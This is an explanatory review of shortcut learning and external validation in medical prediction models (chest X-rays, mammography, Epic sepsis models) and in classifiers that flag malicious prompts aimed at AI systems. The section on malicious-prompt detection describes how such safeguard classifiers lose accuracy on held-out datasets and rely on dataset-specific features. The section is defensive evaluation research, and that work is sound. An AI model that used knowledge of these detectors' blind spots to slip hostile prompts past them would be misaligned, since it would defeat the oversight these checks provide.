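Testing whether a classifier can identify the source of the data is easy, but success is weak evidence by itself because it shows that a model could use the source, not that the model under study does. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. The researchers trained a model on a Canadian screening program and got an AUC of 0.737 on other patients from that program. They then added abnormal cases from two outside datasets to the training set, while all the normal cases still came from the Canadian program. AUC on the same test patients fell to between 0.620 and 0.644. With the same image features, a classifier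 could tell the three datasets apart almost perfectly.

A shortcut would explain this result. Every outside image in the enlarged training set was abnormal, so a model could learn to label an image abnormal by recognizing that it came from outside, which doesn't help on a test set with no outside images. But the outside datasets also contained mostly clear cancers, and one consisted of digitized film, so the model may instead have learned the wrong features for early cancer. Adding normal cases from the same outside sources would help separate the two explanations, but those datasets have none.

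### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The experiment used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

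They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table compares each model's AUC on new patients from its training hospitals with its AUC on patients at other hospitals.

| Training hospitals | In-domain AUC | Out-of-domain AUC | Significant drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | Yes |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 (Indiana) | No |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | Yes |
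| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 (Indiana) | No |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) | Yes |

Only three of the five comparisons showed a significant drop. The other two don't prove that the models transferred well, because Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error on its AUCs are about 0.08. The significant drops between NIH and Mount Sinai have several possible causes. Most Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The software that labeled them counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser standard than at the other two sites.

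The model trained on both hospitals had the largest gap, but it also had the highest AUC at Indiana. When Zech and colleagues tested it on each training hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It therefore ranked Indiana's patients about as well as it ranked patients within either training hospital. Its unusual AUC of 0.931 came from mixing the two hospitals in one test.

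A simple rule helps to explain that figure. Suppose we ignore the image and rank every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. If *a* is the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai and *b* is the share of other cases that come from NIH, the rule's AUC is

(a + b)/2,

because pairs from the same hospital are ties and count as half. The overall pneumonia rates imply that *a* is about 0.92 and *b* about 0.80, for an AUC of 0.86. The researchers calculated 0.861 on the actual test set. A rule that never looks at a lung thus beats both single-hospital models' in-domain scores.

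About 73% of the pairs used to compute the joint AUC consist of a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai and an unaffected patient from NIH. A model that recognizes the hospital can rank nearly all of these pairs correctly. In the pooled data, the odds of pneumonia are about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at NIH, so a model that minimizes its average error should give a Mount Sinai image a higher probability than an otherwise identical NIH image.

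### Recognizing the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a network to see whether it could identify the hospital an image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai, over 99.9% in each case. For Indiana, which had far fewer training images, it was right 95.6% of the time.

One obvious clue to the hospital is the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, since hospitals use different tokens. But cropping out the corners wouldn't have solved the problem. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that differences in image processing or compression may also reveal the hospital.

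The same problem can arise within one hospital, so developers can't assume that a model built for a single hospital avoids it. Another network identified whether portable scans came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The two units used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colors, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

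### Changing the pneumonia rate on purpose

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied the link between hospital and pneumonia. They built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In each dataset, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and men and women had it equally often. Only the division of cases between the hospitals differed. They trained a model on each dataset, then tested it on new patients sampled in the same way and on the unaltered Indiana images.

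The column for the hospital-only rule below is calculated from the formula above.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC of hospital-only rule | Model's AUC, both hospitals | Model's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

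When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the models did about as well at Indiana as at those hospitals. As the rates moved apart in either direction, scores rose at the training hospitals but not at Indiana. Since the researchers set the rates themselves, the rise is good evidence that the models used the hospital, or something closely tied to it, to predict pneumonia.

The evidence that this made them worse on the Indiana data is weaker. All four unequal datasets led to lower Indiana scores than the balanced one, but the confidence intervals are wide, from 0.552 to 0.730 for the last row and from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced dataset. The significance tests compare each model's own two scores and don't test whether Indiana scores differ between models.

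It is also unclear why a hospital cue should lower AUC at Indiana. If a model added the same amount to every score from a given hospital, its AUC within Indiana would not change. AUC can fall if some Indiana images look more like Mount Sinai's than others do, so that the cue changes how the model ranks the patients. It can also fall if the model learned less about lungs because the cue was easy to use. The experiment does not distinguish these two mechanisms.

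Another limitation is that changing the pneumonia rates also changes which hospital supplies the cases. In the last row, 99% of the cases come from Mount Sinai, which has sicker patients and looser labels, so the model may have learned to recognize pneumonia differently. This can't fully explain the lower Indiana scores, because scores there were also lower when nearly all the cases came from NIH. But the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from this difference and how much came from site-specific cues.

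### COVID-19 models that recognized their datasets

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers built models to detect the disease in chest X-rays. They often took images of COVID-19 patients from one collection and images of other patients from another. In those datasets, an image's source perfectly predicted whether the patient had COVID-19, an extreme form of the link between source and diagnosis at Mount Sinai and NIH.

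DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated such models. One dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images, many of them cropped from scientific papers, with 112,120 earlier images from NIH. Another combined COVID-19 images from a regional hospital system in Valencia, Spain, with images of other patients from one hospital in the same region. Models trained on either dataset had an AUC of about 0.99 on new patients from that dataset. On the other dataset, their AUC fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other, a loss of roughly half their advantage over chance (0.5). The researchers had expected the Valencia models to transfer better because all their training images came from one region, but the performance of those models fell by a similar amount.

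DeGrave and colleagues tested possible explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so network size was not the cause. Differences in labeling could also have explained it, since images in scientific papers may show clearer signs of disease than images from everyone with a positive laboratory test. But the gap remained when the researchers counted Valencia patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

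They also changed the suspected cues directly. In one experiment, they swapped the left-right markers between an image of a COVID-19 patient and an image of someone without the disease. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the person without the disease, but fell only from 99.995% to 98.8% for the patient. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had far less effect. In another image, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised the estimated odds of disease several hundredfold.

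These edits test something different from the Mount Sinai experiment. Because the lungs stayed the same, the edits show that the marker and the position of the shoulders can change this model's output, but they don't measure how much of the overall drop each cue caused. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) shows that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the machine and its settings and can't be removed by cutting out part of the image, can also act as shortcuts for COVID-19.

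DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, he and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. The pneumonia experiment supports this advice, because in its balanced dataset, recognizing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the gap almost vanished.

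### Shortcuts that other hospitals share

A small generalization gap doesn't rule out shortcuts, because the same shortcut can work at two hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both new and familiar hospitals. If men have COVID-19 more often than women in both places, a model can score above chance in both by recognizing men. Patient positioning, which helped their models, also differed between patients with and without COVID-19 in similar ways in the two datasets. They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of disease. That is plausible, since about half of the performance disappeared on external data and some of the rest may have come from shared cues, but they did not measure that proportion directly.

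*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) reports the same problem with models that answer questions about a text. Some external test sets exposed shortcuts much better than others, probably partly because separate datasets encourage the same shortcuts. Models trained on two of the datasets that led to less shortcut use still relied significantly on three and four, respectively, of the seven shortcuts examined.

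Medical practice can create cues that appear at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. In the NIH data, images of collapsed lungs often show the tube. A model that detects tubes may do well at every hospital, yet miss the untreated patients in an emergency department who need the diagnosis most. Testing separately on patients without tubes would expose this problem, but testing on more hospitals would not.

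### Shifts that researchers add themselves

The pneumonia and COVID-19 studies used cues already in the data. Researchers can instead add their own cue, which lets them choose how strong it is and when it reverses. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) did this in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, using the records of 30,680 intensive care patients across the United States. The task was to predict from the first 48 hours whether a patient would die in the hospital. They trained on the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested on the South.

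On the unaltered data, a model given ordinary training on the other regions lost no performance in the South. Its AUC there was 0.879, compared with 0.852 for a model trained on data from the South itself, which included about 40% fewer patients. The researchers conclude that moving to the South was probably not a real domain shift for this task.

They then added a column to the records that copied the outcome but was wrong for a set share of patients. In the South it was wrong 90% of the time, so a model that relied on it would perform badly there. The table shows how AUC in the South depended on the column's reliability in training. "Best alternative" is the highest score among seven specialized methods, including IRM, CORAL and Group DRO. The table's last column shows ordinary training again, but with settings chosen on a separate group of hospitals where the added column was right half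 the time.

| Column wrong in the three training regions | Ordinary training | Best alternative | Ordinary training, separate validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10%, 20% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.678 |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.697 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.865 |

With the most reliable column, ordinary training did much worse than chance. The patients and their other data were unchanged, so the added column must have caused the fall in AUC from 0.879 to 0.305. The specialized methods recovered little of the loss. Choosing settings on hospitals where the cue was useless helped far more, raising AUC by 0.37 without changing the training method. This is a favorable case because the researchers designed the validation hospitals to fall between the training regions and the South, which developers can't do if they don't know which cue will fail.

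Deleting a misleading input may not remove the cue either. In another version, Zhang and colleagues sampled patients so that sex predicted death in opposite directions in the Midwest and the South. In the Midwest training data, 80% of men and 5% of women died, while in the South 10% of men and 50% of women did. A model trained the ordinary way with sex as an input scored 0.652 in the South. Without that input it scored 0.766, still well below the 0.886 scored by a model trained on the South's altered data. The remaining inputs include weight, which differs on average between men and women, so a model can probably still infer something about sex from them.

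These experiments show what a strong cue can do but not how often such cues occur, because the researchers set the cue's strength and chose to reverse it. The same paper's results on real chest X-rays are more typical of what hospitals face. Ordinary training on two American collections gave an AUC of 0.718 for pneumonia at a Spanish hospital, compared with 0.841 for a model trained there. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a classifier could identify the source of images from these collections almost perfectly. The pneumonia model could therefore have used an image's source as a shortcut, but neither study varied the link between collection and pneumonia, so the cause of the lower AUC is still unknown.

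### Detecting malicious prompts

Text also carries traces of its source. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes a classifier that identified which of three chat datasets a conversation came from 72.5% of the time, using only the users' messages. Companies use classifiers to flag malicious prompts, which people write to misuse or take control of an AI system. Traces of the source matter here because developers often train these classifiers on a mixture of public datasets, some containing only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones.

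In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied leave-one-domain-out testing to malicious prompt detection, treating each dataset as a domain. He combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious, and merged two similar datasets for the holdout tests, which left 17. In his classifiers, a language model (Llama 3.1 8B in the main experiments) processes each prompt, and a logistic regression uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the prompt is malicious.

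The AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where prompts from every dataset appear in both training and test data, but 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. The gap between the two was 8.0 to 16.5 points for three other language models. On the six datasets that came with their own test sets, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points when the rest of the dataset was left out of training.

The fall in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 may partly reflect differences in how the classifiers scale their scores. A different classifier scores each held-out dataset, and the pooled AUC compares all those scores directly. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another, so a score of 0.3 could be strong evidence of a malicious prompt in one dataset and weak evidence in another. This makes it hard to choose a single threshold, but the classifiers could still separate malicious from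 harmless prompts within each dataset.

The result also depends on what counts as a domain. Two of the datasets contain direct requests for harmful content. The classifier caught 71.1% of their prompts when Fomin held them out one at a time, but 44.6% when he held out both together. Holding out one dataset can therefore be too easy a test if a similar one remains in the training data.

### Measuring which features depend on one dataset

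Fomin next trained classifiers to identify which dataset a prompt came from. One used features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that converts a language model's activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept. This classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 89.1% for one that used the raw activations, as the main malicious-prompt classifier does, and 5.6% for guessing.

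To find features that depend on particular datasets, he compared the classifier's coefficients with and without each one. If w_j is the coefficient of feature *j* after training on everything, and w_j^(−i) is its coefficient when dataset *i* is left out, the feature's retention is

r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j ).

Suppose a feature's coefficient is 2.0 with all the data. If the coefficient stays at 1.8 or more whichever dataset is left out, the feature's retention is at least 0.9. If leaving out one dataset cuts the coefficient to 0.1, retention is 0.05, even if the coefficient is stable when any other dataset is left out. Negative retention means that the feature switches from indicating malicious prompts to indicating harmless ones, or the reverse.

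Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, and 14 of the 50 most influential features met this definition. Six of the 14 were clearly more active on malicious prompts, so simply comparing how often each feature appears in each class would have missed them. The share of features counted as shortcuts rises with the cutoff, from 14% at 0.3 to 28% at 0.5 and 56% at 0.7.

Low retention shows that a feature depends on a dataset, but not always that it is a shortcut. If only one dataset covers a certain kind of malicious prompt, a feature that correctly detects that kind will lose its coefficient when the dataset is left out. It will then have low retention, just like a feature that detects the dataset's formatting. Fomin checked that high-retention features separate malicious from harmless prompts better on several other measures, but a feature that correctly detects a rare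 attack could score poorly on those measures too.

### The single-class objection

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so recognizing any of these eleven datasets is enough to label its prompts correctly. One could object that the gap is an artifact of this odd collection and is weak evidence about classifiers trained on better data.

Fomin replies that the gap also appears on mixed datasets, where recognizing the source isn't enough to determine the answer. On five of them, the gap ranged from 3.4 to 22.2 points, with a weighted average of 12.5. He left out a sixth because 95% of its prompts are malicious. Including it would have raised the average to 41.1.

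This is a good reply to the claim that the gap exists only where the test data have a single class, but it is less convincing about the training data. A classifier trained on single-class datasets may still use their shortcuts on a mixed one, and Fomin reports that single-class datasets contributed most of the shortcut features. Training only on balanced, mixed datasets would be a more direct test.

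### Why the remedies failed

If recognizable datasets cause the gap, removing the information that identifies them should shrink it. Fomin tried seven remedies, and the table shows how each changed the overall score on held-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Penalize features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
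| Weight each prompt by the inverse of its dataset's size | −1.0 points |
| Weight it by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 points |
| Give each category of prompt equal weight | −0.8 points |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 points |
| Set the identified shortcut features to zero (on Google's Gemma 3) | +0.7 points |

None of the methods Fomin tried came close to closing the gap, although he did not search exhaustively for the best settings. The most informative failure was removing 16 directions that identify datasets, which raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one held-out dataset but lowered it by 34.4 on another. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also seems to help detect malicious prompts. Fomin describes the two as partly overlapping but says this does not prove a causal connection.

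He also deleted the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier, but this changed the average AUC on mixed datasets by only 0.1 point, apparently because other features made up for them. He rightly concludes, "we therefore do not claim shortcuts cause the gap." The holdout test shows that ordinary cross-validation overstates performance on new datasets. The retention scores suggest a possible reason, but new topics, formats or labeling rules could also contribute.

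A version of the pneumonia experiment could help settle the question. Researchers could sample the mixed datasets so that malicious prompts are equally common in each, then resample them so that the prompts are more common in some, and test every classifier on a held-out dataset. Fomin's class balancing comes closest to this, but weighting cannot balance a dataset that has only one class. Janizek made the same point to the Allen School about COVID-19 images. He said corrections that work for weaker associations fail when the source predicts the answer perfectly.

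## Clinical models tested at other hospitals

Medical researchers usually measure how well a finished model transfers through external validation, which means testing it on patients from other sites or periods. Much of the recent evidence concerns a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals. The model, which Epic has released in two versions, warns doctors that a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is often fatal. Its measured accuracy varies between hospitals, but it varies about as much with how researchers define sepsis and which predictions they count.

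### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations and got an AUC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same test, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its precision). About 6.6% of the hospitalizations involved sepsis. In 1,000 such hospitalizations, the model would flag about 180 patients, 22 of them with sepsis, and miss another 44 patients who had it.

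The definition of sepsis changed along with the hospital, so the fall in AUC can't be attributed to the move alone. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the difference in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from IHPI, the university's health policy institute. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

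Later tests suggest that the model also scores low outside Michigan. Patel and colleagues combined eleven results into an average AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Nine of the results came from a single study of nine hospitals, where AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. For a new hospital, the method used earlier for the five Beijing hospitals gives a 95% range from about 0.50, which is chance, to about 0.79, a score Epic might have advertised. This range is rough, partly because two of the eleven results come from the same Michigan hospital.

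Some of Epic's other models held up much better. The table compares Epic's own figures with the external results that Patel and colleagues collected.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | Average external AUC | Range of external results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
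| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

The deterioration model's performance barely fell on average, although its results varied widely. Some of the larger gaps have causes other than a change of hospital. Two of the three external studies of the end-of-life model covered only cancer patients, who are probably harder to rank because their risks are more alike. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or older, and the model's AUC was 0.82.

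### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 still used version 1. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 at four health systems, on 227,091 visits by adults who came to the emergency department or stayed in the hospital. For each health system, they found the score at which the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases.

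| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients without sepsis correctly left unflagged | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Sepsis rate among patients tested | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median length of visit | 0.9 days | 1.25 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |

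Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites of its own. Two of the four independent results were better than Epic's, and only Michigan's was worse.

However, every site had tuned the model on its own past patients before using it, so none of these hospitals was a held-out domain by the strict definition. Only the time period was new. The study tests a deployment procedure in which a hospital takes Epic's design, tunes it on local records and applies the tuned model to later patients. Wong and colleagues say they cannot tell how the model would perform without tuning.

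The comparison with version 1 can't show what tuning adds either. Version 1 had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four systems, and version 2 had a higher AUC at each of them. But the versions also differ in model type and in the definition of sepsis used for their training data. To isolate the effect of tuning, a hospital would have to run tuned and untuned copies of version 2 on the same patients.

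Tuning also makes the alert scores harder to interpret. Each system ran its own version of the model, so a score of 30 may mean different things at different systems. The spread in alert thresholds, from 14 to 37, shows that a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold, but with different versions in use, it isn't evidence that one fixed scale shifted between hospitals. At Michigan, a threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases.

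MetroHealth had the highest AUC but lower precision than Oregon or Emory, because sepsis was rarer there. If *s* is sensitivity, *c* is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model leaves unflagged and *p* is the sepsis rate, then

precision = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

With Oregon's sepsis rate and the same *s* and *c*, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct instead of a fifth.

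The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Flagging 60% of the remaining 70% is only 42% of the original cases. At Emory, where the rule removed 10%, the equivalent is 54%.

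Wong and colleagues suggest that the model did better at Emory and MetroHealth because sepsis is easier to predict in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it in the hospital. Most sepsis cases at both systems began in the emergency department. The patients without sepsis probably matter too. The median visit lasted 22 hours at Michigan and 30 in Oregon but only about five at Emory and MetroHealth, so many of the patients the model had to rank below the sepsis cases there were probably emergency visitors who soon went home.

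Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a large difference of this kind at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system that trained version 2 on its own records. AUC was 0.89 over all 198,494 visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In about 68% of visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Part of the difference between the four systems may likewise come from differences in their patients rather than in how well the model had adapted to each system.

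The model's alerts were also live during the four-system study, which could have inflated its accuracy. The definition of sepsis requires that a doctor order a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to do both. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and version 1 had already been sending alerts. Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by hiding the model's scores from clinicians.

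### Which predictions count

Epic's models score each patient several times an hour, so evaluators have to decide which scores to use. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) evaluated version 1 three times on the same 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, taking each patient's highest score over a different period each time.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
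|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row counts detections as correct even if they came after sepsis had begun. The second still includes patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from doctors' treatment decisions. Early scores also use less information, which could lower accuracy even in a model without treatment inputs.

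Version 2 depends less on what doctors already suspect. At the four health systems, removing scores from after the first relevant order lowered AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03. At Mass General Brigham, AUC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. However, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactic acid test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

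Researchers also choose whether to evaluate each hospitalization once or each prediction separately. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both on the same 31,951 hospitalizations, using an untuned copy of version 2 that ran silently at three Boston-area hospitals.

| | Per hospitalization | Per prediction |
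|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Precision with an alert threshold of 25 | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

For the first column, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. For the second, at each hour of a stay, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated a separate AUC for each hour after admission and averaged them.

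Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-hospitalization method overstates the model's performance. It selects scores using the time of sepsis onset, which doctors don't know in advance, and it discards false alarms from earlier in the stays of patients who later develop sepsis. The per-prediction method is closer to what a doctor faces when an alert appears, but its result depends on how the hospital handles alerts. When the researchers simulated muting the model for eight hours after each alert, AUC fell to 0.53, apparently because muting after early false alarms suppressed later warnings.

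The drop from 0.86 to 0.62 is more than twice the difference between the best and worst of the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues. But the unit of analysis mattered less in other studies of version 2. Per-prediction AUC was 0.03 to 0.14 lower at those four systems, depending on the site and how far ahead the model had to predict, and 0.05 lower at Mass General Brigham.

The hourly averaging may explain why the drop was so much larger in the study by Tuttle and colleagues. At their hospitals, high scores were most common just after arrival, and 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours. If one AUC covers predictions from every hour, as it appears to in the other two studies, a model can raise its AUC by giving high scores to patients who have just arrived. Comparing patients only at the same hour removes that advantage, much as testing within one hospital in the chest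 X-ray experiments removed the benefit of recognizing the hospital. The studies also differ in other ways, so this explanation is unproven.

Even with the same patients and scores, AUC depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues compared three standard definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. That range of 0.09 is almost as wide as the range of 0.10 across the four health systems. Under any one definition, AUC differed by at most 0.05 between academic and community hospitals.

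### Seven hospitals in Sichuan and four in Dhaka

Researchers with data from several hospitals can avoid some of these problems by running leave-one-domain-out tests that score every hospital the same way. Two such studies from 2026 had very different results.

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, tried to predict which of 21 respiratory pathogens a patient had. They used records of 21,395 patients at seven hospitals in Sichuan, China. The model had 15 inputs, all available before any laboratory result. Seven described the date, and the rest included age, occupation and specimen type. Macro-F1 was 0.155 on a random fifth of the patients and averaged 0.107 on held-out hospitals, a fall of 30.9%. AUC, averaged over the pathogens, fell 11.2%, from 0.770 to 0.684. Since chance gives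 an AUC of 0.5, the model lost 32% of its advantage over chance.

Das, Kundu and Tanny (2026), in *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka*, used a public dataset of 1,782 patients at four hospitals in Dhaka. Their model predicted whether each patient's record showed a death. Its AUC was 0.769 when they fitted and tested it on all the patients, and 0.753 when they held out each hospital in turn. Some of this small gap is probably ordinary overfitting, because the first figure comes from the same patients used to fit the model.

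The tasks differ in how well their inputs carry over to other hospitals. In Dhaka, the main predictor was cancer stage, which should mean much the same at any hospital. Recorded mortality rose from 16% at stage I to 79% at stage IV. In Sichuan, the model had to infer a pathogen from facts such as a patient's age and the time of year. How those facts relate to the pathogen depends on local outbreaks and on who comes to each hospital. Across the seven hospitals, the median age ranged from 5 to 35, and the share of patients with more than one pathogen ranged from 4.5% to 40.5%.

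The four Dhaka hospitals, by contrast, had almost the same recorded mortality, between 42.7% and 43.6%. A statistical test for differences gave a p-value of 0.99, meaning that randomly assigning patients to hospitals would almost always produce larger differences. Holding out a hospital was therefore much like holding out a random quarter of the patients. Das and colleagues could not check whether anyone had cleaned the data or removed records before publishing them. Their result is weak evidence about hospitals whose patients differ more.

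The Sichuan model performed poorly even at familiar hospitals, so its 30.9% loss is weak evidence of how much a useful diagnostic model would lose. Macro-F1 and AUC also gave nearly unrelated rankings of the seven hospitals, with a rank correlation of about −0.04. Dazhou Central Hospital had the best macro-F1 (0.140) but an AUC of only 0.660, while a hospital in Nanchong had a macro-F1 of 0.084 and an AUC of 0.735. F1 depends on how common each pathogen is and on thresholds carried over from the training hospitals, so some of its fall may come from changed infection rates. The fall in AUC suggests that the model also became worse at ranking patients.

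A clinical model can lose very little performance at a new hospital if its input almost states the answer. Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, trained models to tell whether a doctor's note recorded a diagnosis of heart failure. AUC was 0.927 when they trained at one Boston hospital and tested at another, and 0.968 in the opposite direction, the same as in cross-validation on both hospitals together. The strongest cues were phrases such as "congestive heart failure", which doctors at both hospitals use. The researchers seem to have chosen the phrases using notes from both hospitals, so neither was fully held out.

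### Why no validation is final

These results support the argument in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) that a good result at one new hospital, or even at dozens, cannot establish that a model will work at the next. Patients and measurements differ between places, and both change over time.

Differences between patients can lower AUC even if a model is equally sound everywhere. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUC was 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for differences in the patients raised the external AUC to 0.68. The external patients came from clinical trials and were more alike, which made them harder to rank and accounted for about a third of the drop.

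Two hospitals can record the same variable but measure it differently. In a study of ovarian tumors, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% across clinicians, because they differed in how thoroughly they asked and in what they counted as hormonal therapy. Better measurement at a new hospital can even make a model perform worse, because the model was trained on cruder measurements.

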